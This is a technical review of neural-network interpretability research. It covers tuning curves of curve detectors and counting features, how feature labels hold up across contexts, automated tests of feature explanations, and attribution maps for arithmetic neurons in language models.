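*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way, though nobody had designed it to. The researchers varied the orientation of natural images, and then of curves they drew. Each neuron's activity, plotted against orientation, formed a tuning curve with one bell-shaped peak. As the orientation changed, one neuron's activity fell while the next one's rose, and together the ten neurons covered most orientations. Neurons that respond to two orientations helped fill the remaining gaps.

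Varying the curvature of the drawings as well as their orientation gave a map with two axes. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The active region was roughly triangular, because a tightly bent curve contains more orientations than a nearly straight one. It also had thin streaks where a barely visible change in the drawing changed the activation sharply.

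A tuning curve alone can't rule out that a neuron responds to something else that often accompanies curves. For instance, many of the photographs that most activated one neuron showed clocks. Cammarata and colleagues traced this neuron's activation back to the previous layer and found that the curves in these photographs were responsible. They also used a program to adjust images to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images always showed curves, even when they set the program to favor varied images.

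The neurons are weakly active on straight edges, so another possibility was that they respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the researchers drew angles. A neuron responded when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. Rounding the corner increased the response further.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation, but weak activations were much more common. Curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the neuron's total activation. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because tracing the activations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

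These checks show that curves in an image activate the neurons, but not how much the network relies on the neurons to classify photographs. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), worked out the neurons' algorithm from the network's weights and tested this explanation by using it to build artificial curve neurons by hand. The artificial neurons responded much like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations.

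A neuron whose response peaks for certain curves is not necessarily a curve detector. One neuron in the next layer seemed to respond most strongly to curves that face upwards, with puzzling extra responses at two other orientations. Photographs showed that it responds to the round tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Start years and end years

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two more digits. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how it favours years after the start year. They mapped how strongly individual MLP neurons raised or lowered the score of each possible end year. One axis of the map is the start year, which is the input, and the other is the end year, which is a possible output. According to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the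 neurons jointly suppress years before the start year and promote later ones.

They have to work together because of how such a map is built. For start year y and end year z, a neuron's direct effect is

effect(y, z) = activation(y) × output weight(z)

Every row of the map is therefore the same pattern of output weights multiplied by one number, so the boundary between suppressed and promoted years cannot move as the start year changes. Several neurons together can produce a moving boundary. Suppose four neurons become active at start years of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and each suppresses all end years below its own threshold. With a start year of 45, the first two are active, so end years below 20 are suppressed twice, those from 20 to 39 once, and the rest not at all. With a start year of 85, all four are active and the suppression reaches 79. With more neurons, the boundary would move in smaller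 steps.

Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. It then mapped the most influential features over about 100 start years. One feature promoted late end years almost regardless of the start year, and favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire found this puzzling, but it follows from the formula, because a feature that is active for every start year must have the same pattern in every row.

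Other features were active only for narrow ranges of start years. One was active from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from 10 to about 30, and another was active only for 11. Goodfire had selected them all from a single prompt with start year 11, and suspects that similar features exist for other years. If so, the features divide up the start years as curve detectors divide up orientations. But one influential feature promoted early end years, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire did not test the features by changing them, and the maps alone don't show which ones GPT-2 Small needs.

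### Counting characters in a line

Many texts that language models learn from, such as source code and old emails, have a fixed maximum line width. To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, but tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. One of its prompts has a limit of 50 characters and ends with the line "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

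The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens with the same character count. The wording varies freely, unlike in an arithmetic sweep, where it stays fixed, but averaging removes most of its influence. The features came from a crosscoder, which is related to the transcoder and learns one set of features for several layers.

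Ten features in the early layers had smooth, overlapping tuning curves. For example, two were active on the word "called", one that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another that responds to counts of about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts covered wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

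### The curve behind the peaks

The overlap suggested that the features represented something continuous. To check, the researchers averaged Haiku's own activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions held 95% of the variation among them. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. A straight-line fit also predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on that fit alone would have missed the curve.

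As with the numbers in GPT-J, if the counts lay on a straight line, noise could make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart unless the vectors for high counts were very long. Bending the line through several dimensions leaves more space between neighbours while keeping the vectors at similar lengths.

A continuous position can look like a set of separate detectors. In a simple example, count n lies on a circle at an angle of 3.6n degrees, so 100 counts make one full turn. One feature points towards count 10 and another towards count 20. Each feature's activation is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the current position, minus a threshold of 0.81, or zero if the result is negative.

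| Character count | Feature for 10 | Feature for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.19 |

Ten such features, spaced ten counts apart, would have overlapping peaks, and usually two would be active at once. The circle they describe has only two coordinates, and twenty features with a higher threshold would describe the same circle with narrower peaks. Someone who labelled the features one at a time would get a list of ranges, and would miss that the relative activity of two neighbouring features gives the count between their peaks. Haiku's curve is more complicated, since it bends through six dimensions and need not return to its starting point.

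### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Attention heads then compare the two representations. A head multiplies the vectors at the current position and at each earlier position by learned weights, and attends most to the position where the dot product of the results is largest.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity between the directions for character counts and those for line widths. In the residual stream, each count best matched the equal width, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the weights of one attention head were applied, the similarity of the best matches rose to almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

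On the circle, a head could do this by rotating the count forward by d characters. For count i and width k, the dot product is then

cos(3.6° × (i + d − k))

With d = 8, this reaches its maximum of 1 at 42 characters on a 50-character line and at 92 characters on a 100-character line. If both quantities were positions on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no such peak. At 42 characters, it would be larger for a line width of 100 than for a width of 50, even though the 100-character line is less than half full.

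Haiku distinguishes all the distances that matter by combining the output of several heads with different offsets. A single head is not enough because its output can be similar at different distances, as one head's was with 5 and with 17 characters remaining.

Later features combine the space remaining with the length of the next word, so their maps have two axes again. Some promote a line break and are active wherever the word is too long for the space. A single unit can detect this one-sided condition from separate contributions of the two lengths. Others suppress the break and are active only when the word barely fits. Their active region is a diagonal band, so by the parallelogram constraint, detecting it requires an intermediate step if the two lengths contribute separately.

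Near the end of the model, the two lengths vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without in 91% of comparisons. This test used the true next word, which Haiku doesn't always predict correctly.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by removing the curve's directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

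They also changed the count in the aluminum prompt. If a is the original activation and μ is the average activation for a given count, the new activation for count c is

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

They made the matching change at the previous word, whose count is lower. Changing only the curve's six dimensions altered whether Haiku predicted a line break. A similar change to the representation of the remaining space also altered the prediction. These tests are good evidence that Haiku uses the quantity as a whole, but they don't show that each of the ten features has its own role.

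In another test, the explanation led the researchers to an error they could cause by changing only the text, not the model's activations. In listings of code changes, some of the heads that normally find the previous line break attend to the symbol "@@" instead. In the aluminum prompt, the model had predicted a line break with a probability of 79%, and inserting "@@" without changing the line length disrupted that prediction. The researchers also tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly symbols from code, and insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

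### Many peaks, one quantity

Gurnee and colleagues say that a list of separate features and their connections may be correct but makes the computation look more complicated than it is, which they call a "complexity tax". For example, to describe how the model compares the count with the line width, researchers would need a connection for every pair of count and width features. Using the curves, they can describe all of these connections as one rotation.

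The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They had first looked for the mechanism without them and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Example texts did not help much either, since dozens of features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths.

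The number of peaks in Haiku is not entirely arbitrary. Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, perhaps because every line starts at zero, which fixes the position of the first peak. But some features also split by line width or by closeness to the end of the line. Three features would look like duplicates if plotted against the count alone, because they were active over roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45. One responded at all line widths, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line.

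Curve detectors may also be parts of a single continuous structure. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained an auxiliary model on InceptionV1 whose units are blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop as the researchers rotated a drawn curve. Waves with one, two and three cycles per full turn made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The two-cycle wave has the same value for curves that face opposite ways, which Fel and colleagues think explains why some curve neurons respond to both. Cammarata and colleagues had seen such double responses in earlier layers, where the second peak was weaker.

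Fel and colleagues think the many separate curve features that other auxiliary models find are artefacts of those models. This can't be the whole explanation for the separate peaks, because the original curve detectors are neurons in the network itself. Their method also looks for blocks by design, so it would tend to group related responses. Their evidence for the loop comes from how the network responds to drawn curves, whereas Gurnee and colleagues also changed the position on the curve and saw the prediction change.

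### Line position in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for representations of line position in open models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. They found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. They also compared position features with automatically written descriptions and found cases where the descriptions fail.

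Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether the peaks in Gemma 3 4B appear only in transcoder features or also in individual neurons. They divided passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and plotted tuning curves for features and neurons. Of the eight cleanest peaked features in layer 20, seven each followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. Many of the separate peaks therefore exist in the model itself.

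The correlations for the matches ranged from 0.44 to 0.98. One of the seven features had a tuning curve similar to its neuron's but sharper, and its weights did not match the neuron's. The eighth feature had a broad peak and no matching neuron. Its curve correlated above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, none of which had similar weights. Many units can respond to the same range of positions, so a similar tuning curve is weak evidence that a feature copies a particular neuron.

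The result also applies only to the clearest features in one layer. With a looser definition of a peak, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 142 features across all 34 layers, and only 27 of them had weights that matched a neuron's. The looser definition included many blunt peaks, so the low share doesn't contradict the result for layer 20, but it shows how much that result depends on which features are selected.

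Neurons with separate peaks can also coexist with a continuous curve. Gemma's average activations for each character count form a smooth spiral in layers 18 to 22, and features that match neurons first appear in layer 18. In layer 21, two features matched the same neuron but had slightly shifted peaks, so counting peaks in a transcoder would overstate the number of separate units in the model.

In Gemma, the directions that represent position had the strongest effect on line-break predictions in layers 0 to 5, where the counts did not yet form a clear spiral. The tuning curves were clearest in the later layers, but removing neurons with peaked tuning curves there reduced the accuracy of line-break predictions only slightly.

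## Whether a map holds for other wordings and ordinary text

A sweep presents numbers in a fixed template, but language models also process numbers in tables, dates, code and stories. A label taken from the map can fail in these other contexts, because the unit may stay inactive on inputs that fit the label or respond to things the template never includes.

### The 6 + 9 feature outside sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's lookup-table feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated on many passages of ordinary text with no written sum.

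One example was a table of start and end times for astronomical observations. The previous observations had lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. Another was a table of monthly costs that rose by about 9,000 a month, in one case from 26,880 to 35,820. Neither cost ends in 6 or 9, but in thousands the step is roughly 26+9=35, which is presumably the sum the feature responds to.

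Academic citations were also fairly common. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The journal publishes one volume a year, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, but the citation does not contain the number 1959. In the attribution graph for this prediction, one group of features represented a starting date close to 1960, and a second group represented any starting year whose last digit is 0. These combined with five features that Lindsey and colleagues recognised from their graphs of simple sums.

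In a test of the graph, replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is the expected change, since 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8. Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer, but its indirect effect through the sum features was strong enough to change the prediction.

In ordinary text, the feature also works at positions other than the equals sign, with a four-digit number outside the sweep's range, and with numbers that the model has to infer. The grid could not have shown this, and probably no one would have thought to write a template for journal volumes.

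Ameisen and colleagues first read this feature from example texts as one for sums ending in 5, and the grid then showed that it was for 6 + 9. The citations leave the same ambiguity, because the year always ends in 5. The swap to 1998 doesn't resolve it, since replacing a feature for sums ending in 5 could have the same effect. A journal that began in 1959 would be a better test. Its volume 37 also appeared in 1995, but the sum is 1958 + 37, where the last digits are 8 and 7, so a true 6 + 9 feature should be inactive. A sweep over volume numbers and founding years would include every such case.

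Lookup-table features can also contribute to an intermediate result. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==" with 27, and its features for 4 + 5 are active. These features promote 9 as the output, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Features for the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger. A map made from bare sums would therefore correctly predict that the 4 + 5 features are active here, but would not show which answer they support.

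Lindsey and colleagues also translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese to measure how many features remain active when the wording changes completely. For each layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. A label for a feature in the middle of the model is therefore more likely to hold when the wording changes than a label for one near the input or output.

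### Sums in symbols, words and code

People can write the same calculation in symbols, as a line of Python or as a word problem, and a model may get only one of these versions right. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* examines whether the same neurons do the work in each case. It covers three base Llama models, meaning models without further training to follow instructions. Their accuracy on 2,520 multiplications shows how much the form matters:

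| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

For each form and operation, the researchers took 100 problems that the model had answered correctly and searched for the neurons responsible. They looked only at the last position and, in Llama-3-8B, only from layer 16 onwards. Patching every neuron would have taken too long, so they worked in two stages:

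1. Estimate each neuron's effect with attribution patching. This multiplies the difference between the neuron's activations in two runs by a gradient, the rate at which the result changes with the activation. Keep the best 2,000 neurons in each layer.
2. Patch these 2,000 one at a time and rank them again by their measured effect.

The researchers then compared the rankings for the three forms, measuring overlap as the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap peaked when each list had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined for longer lists. Chance can't explain this, because three random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of about 14,000 would share only about 0.005 neurons on average, and their overlap would grow with their length. The neurons with the largest effects are therefore the most likely to serve all three forms, while lower-ranked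 neurons tend to be specific to one.

The researchers tested whether the shared neurons were sufficient by replacing all the other MLP neurons in the later layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the whole model's, while multiplication and division needed more. They then tested whether the shared neurons were necessary by replacing only those. Faithfulness fell rapidly, whereas replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

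Neither test changed attention or the earlier layers, which the model has to use to find the numbers in a word problem. The paper cites earlier evidence that the attention heads sufficient to move the numbers in simple prompts are not sufficient for word problems or code. The shared neurons are thus a common final stage, much like the layer 18 neurons that Llama also uses for months and hours.

A model sometimes solved a problem in one form but not in another. For these problems, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, using up to 600 pairs of runs for each comparison. When the version in symbols had failed, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from the code or word version corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. For multiplication, copying corrected 80% to 85% of failures. For division, it corrected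 about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results with code were less consistent and got worse with larger sets of neurons. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

The researchers conclude that these failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment is good evidence that the same neurons can set the answer in every form. It is weaker evidence about why the original run failed, because the copied activations come from a run that has already solved the same problem. The original error could have happened in a layer before these neurons.

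A shared neuron can also have different maps in different forms. The share of these neurons that got exactly the same types of label in all three forms averaged 30.6%, but it was 53.9% for addition and only 20.1% for multiplication. These figures compare types of label rather than the maps themselves, and the types are broad. A neuron that responded to sums from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 240 to 270 in code would count as a match, because both ranges fall under "result range". A neuron could also lose a label because its score fell from 0.61 to 0.59, even though its map had barely changed.

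For addition, maps based on the result seem to carry over better than maps based on one operand. Among the shared neurons, 387 had a label for a range of results when the problems were written in symbols, and 389 had one when they were written in code. The number with a label for a range of one operand fell from 167 in symbols to 96 in code.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A label based on ordinary text can be just as narrow as one based on a template. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a neuron can seem to mean something completely different in a different collection of text. BERT is an early Google language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. The paper's "neurons" are the coordinates of this final vector, not hidden neurons inside an MLP block.

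Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label, but the label would have depended on the collection.

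Bolukbasi and colleagues then showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which have no special role in BERT. Across the four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

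The researchers attribute this mainly to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences within a region lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with something in common. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

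Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Most of these trends did not hold in the other collections. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four, though that is still far above the roughly one in 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent.

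The template "calc: a+b=" covers a much narrower range of text than any of these collections, and random directions could produce regular maps on it too. If the model's activations for sums vary in waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, almost any weighted sum of them will have the same periods. Regular stripes therefore don't show that the model uses a particular direction as a unit.

Some units may be less vulnerable to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a neuron tied to a particular next token is likely to behave consistently in any context. The paper's example prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a large, mixed text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

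### How often a feature misses

Most recent research on this problem uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reconstruct their own input. A feature's example texts show where it is active, but not how many similar texts it fails to activate on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. On a grid, low sensitivity would appear as inactive cells among those that fit the feature's rule. If the 6 + 9 feature were active in 150 of the 200 cells that fit its rule, its sensitivity within the template would be 75%.

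Ordinary text has no grid, so they had a language model write the test cases:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten of them from among the strongest.
2. Give these to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and ask for ten similar texts.
3. Run the texts through the original model and count how many activate the feature.

They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the feature, because a description that is too broad produces texts that fail to activate the feature and makes a reliable feature look unreliable.

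Most of the features tested in Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity, but some features with a clear meaning did not. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were the problem, people compared those that had failed to activate a feature with real activating examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, close to the 83% for real ones.

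Feature absorption is one known cause of such misses. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra if there is a separate feature for algebra. Much the same thing happened in Olah's toy transcoder, where a special feature left a hole in a general one.

Sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew. Average scores were 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Haiku's transcoder is far larger, so its features might be even less sensitive, but Tian and colleagues did not test transcoders. They excluded any feature that was active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or that stopped responding when they shortened its examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

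Rare features seem less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests them on paraphrases in autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. A feature can drop out of such an autoencoder because others become stronger, even if its own input stays the same. When a rare feature was active on a text, it was also active on a paraphrase of that text in 69% of cases, but it was active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text in 45% of cases, a difference of only 24 points. The paper's proposed fix raised these rates to 75.5% and 51%, which left the difference almost unchanged.

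The 45% shows why a test also needs texts on which the feature should be inactive, because a feature that is active on everything would have perfect sensitivity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of the features in a dictionary are active on more than 90% of inputs, but in the worst case 10.18% were.

### Tests written by machines

Some systems use the result of each test to decide what to test next. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes four explanations of a feature from the ten examples that activate it most strongly. The system then writes a text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation.

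This procedure corrected several labels from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written descriptions of features. One feature was labeled as responding to English contractions ending in "n't", but it responded only to "can't" and was inactive on "won't" and "don't". Another responded to locks in computer code but not to door locks. Reading the 6 + 9 feature as "the sum ends in 5" was a mistake of the same kind.

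Han and colleagues compared the two sets of explanations by how often texts written from them activated the feature:

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 3 | 75% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 12% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 11 | 12% | 23% |

SAGE did better in all 12 layers tested, but the test covered only ten features per layer. The improvement was smaller when the explanations were used to predict activations on existing text, where SAGE scored 0.65 to 0.83 and Neuronpedia scored 0.52 to 0.70. The Qwen result shows that an explanation can remain poor after several rounds of testing.

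A newer system called DAFI also tests near misses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write texts that fit the description and others that are close to it but shouldn't activate the feature. If A is the share of the fitting texts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2AB / (A + B)

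If every text that fits a description activates the feature, but the description excludes only 20% of the near misses, it scores 33%, compared with a plain average of 60%. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% on 25 features but used more than 17 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI.

DAFI can also start with something close to a sweep. It puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records the feature's activation. The result is a map whose single axis has no natural order. For one feature, this sweep and the later scans took about 590,000 token positions, compared with 4.72 million for a search through a body of text. Descriptions that began from the sweep reached 88.5% after revision, slightly below the 91.4% for those that began from Neuronpedia's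 examples. The sweep sometimes found activating tokens missing from those examples. But a two-word template would miss a feature that depends on a longer context, as the 6 + 9 feature does in citations, so Liu and colleagues let the system change the template and the surrounding text.

High scores on such tests may be misleading, because the same language model writes both the description and the texts that test it. If the model misjudges how far a concept extends, the texts it writes as near misses may be too far from the concept to test the description well. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find the feature for a given concept, separates these roles. An agent can try up to 64 of its own texts per request, but the final evaluation uses texts that it never sees.

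Machine-written examples can also make a description too narrow. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that receives a direction and generates texts to activate it. For 11% of the 512 features tested, none of the texts activated the feature. Descriptions based on the generated texts covered only 38% of the held-out passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on another set of examples. However, they were better at excluding passages that did not activate it. The same could easily happen with addition. A language model given the label "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" would probably write sums and might never produce a table of astronomical observations.

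### Weak activations

Most of these tests treat a feature as either active or inactive, and they often start from its strongest examples. But a unit's meaning can be clear when it is strongly active and less clear when it is weakly active. The curve neurons, for example, responded weakly to many images without an obvious curve. Tian and colleagues leave activation strength to future work, and *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* does not cover weaker activations.

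Han and colleagues give a few examples of weak activations. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B was strongly active on the word "terrestrial" and weakly active on "aquatic" when the two appeared in the same list of habitats. A feature in Gemma 2 9B responded strongly to "IllegalArgument", part of the name of an error in the Java programming language, and weakly to the "Exception" that follows it. These weak responses are related to the strong ones, but we can't tell from a few examples how common unrelated weak responses are.

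Within its template, a sweep detects weak activations better than the text-based tests do, because it records the activation in every cell, however small. If the 6 + 9 feature were also slightly active on all the other sums ending in 5, its operand plot would show faint diagonals between the bright points. Finding the same faint response in ordinary text would require sampling passages from the whole range of activations, including the many passages where the feature is almost inactive.

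## Whether a unit's response shows its role

A label can correctly describe what a unit responds to in every kind of text without showing how the unit affects the model's output. Two units with identical maps can push the output in opposite directions, and a third with the same map can have no effect on it.

### Tuning curves from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the conclusions could be checked. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the pixel most recently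 displayed.

A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak, but none of the five examples in the paper is directly related to pixel brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which affected both the picture and the transistors.

An arithmetic sweep avoids part of this problem because the researcher chooses the numbers and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. But everything the model computes from the two numbers still varies with them. As Jonas and Kording say of nerve cells, a unit can show the same tuning whether it performs a calculation, comes before it or comes after it. A neuron whose map has stripes for sums ending in 5 might help determine the answer or only respond to the result.

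Removing transistors one at a time did not reveal their roles either. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the three games started, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three, and the remaining 385 were needed by only some of the games. Those 385 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that have no special connection to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Ablations on a fixed arithmetic template come closer to that case.

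### Training networks to be less selective

In early work on image networks, researchers often measured a unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the others. They then tried to find out whether selective units matter by ablating them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that if several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect even when the job is essential. They changed the training instead. Their selectivity index for a unit is

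selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the network's average selectivity to the training objective, so that they could reward or penalise it.

A ResNet18 network trained normally on small photographs had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. When Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the normally trained network. A second network lost only about two percentage points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm, lowering ResNet18's accuracy to about 25% in the most extreme case.

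Selectivity could have spread across combinations of units, where measuring single units would miss it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

The experiments show that a network can classify images well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The index is also a crude summary of a unit's response. When there are many classes, a unit that is equally active on half of them and silent on the rest scores only about 0.33, although a map of its responses would be perfectly sharp. Penalising class selectivity therefore doesn't remove every clear pattern.

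### Maps of attribution

One way to include a unit's effect in a map is to plot its attribution instead of its activation. For each prompt, the attribution is

attribution = activation × (change in the output score per unit change in activation)

The second factor is a gradient, which a program can calculate for every neuron at once by working backwards from the output. A neuron that is strongly active but has no influence on the score gets an attribution of zero.

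Arora and colleagues made such maps for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they froze the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity on each prompt. To correct for gated neurons, they also halved the gradient at each multiplication so that the contributions add up correctly. Otherwise, if a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the formula assigns the full 12 to each factor, for a total of 24.

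To find neurons connected to a property, such as ending in 7, they labelled every sum that had it. They then calculated the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a randomly chosen sum with the label than on one without it. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information about the label. Values near 1 or 0 indicate a close connection, but near 0 the neuron's attribution is lower on sums with the label.

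| Property of the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit | For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron above 0.93 |
| Odd or even | One neuron, which favours odd sums |
| Remainder after division by 5 | One neuron in the last layer, which lowers the score unless the sum is divisible by 5 |
| Remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 | All neurons between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Tens digit | Strong matches for each digit, but with noisier maps |

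The remainders for 3, 7 and 9 served as a check, because a model that adds in base ten has no obvious use for them. If the search had found good matches for them too, the matches for last digits would have meant little. Arora and colleagues suspect that the tens-digit neurons respond to the approximate size of the sum.

They knew that Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons with similar activation maps, and used attribution to show that such neurons also contribute to the answer. For example, neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributed an average of 2.40% of the output score on sums ending in 1 and 0.04% on other sums. The search covered only properties of the sum, so it could not have identified lookup-table neurons or neurons that respond to one operand.

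Attribution can also be negative. Neuron 5580 in layer 31 lowered the output score by an average of 1.77% on sums ending in 2 and had almost no effect on other sums. Its activation map might suggest that it promotes answers ending in 2, while its attribution map suggests the opposite. But the output score was the total of the five highest logits, most of which belong to wrong answers, so the neuron could be lowering the logit of the right answer or the logits of wrong ones.

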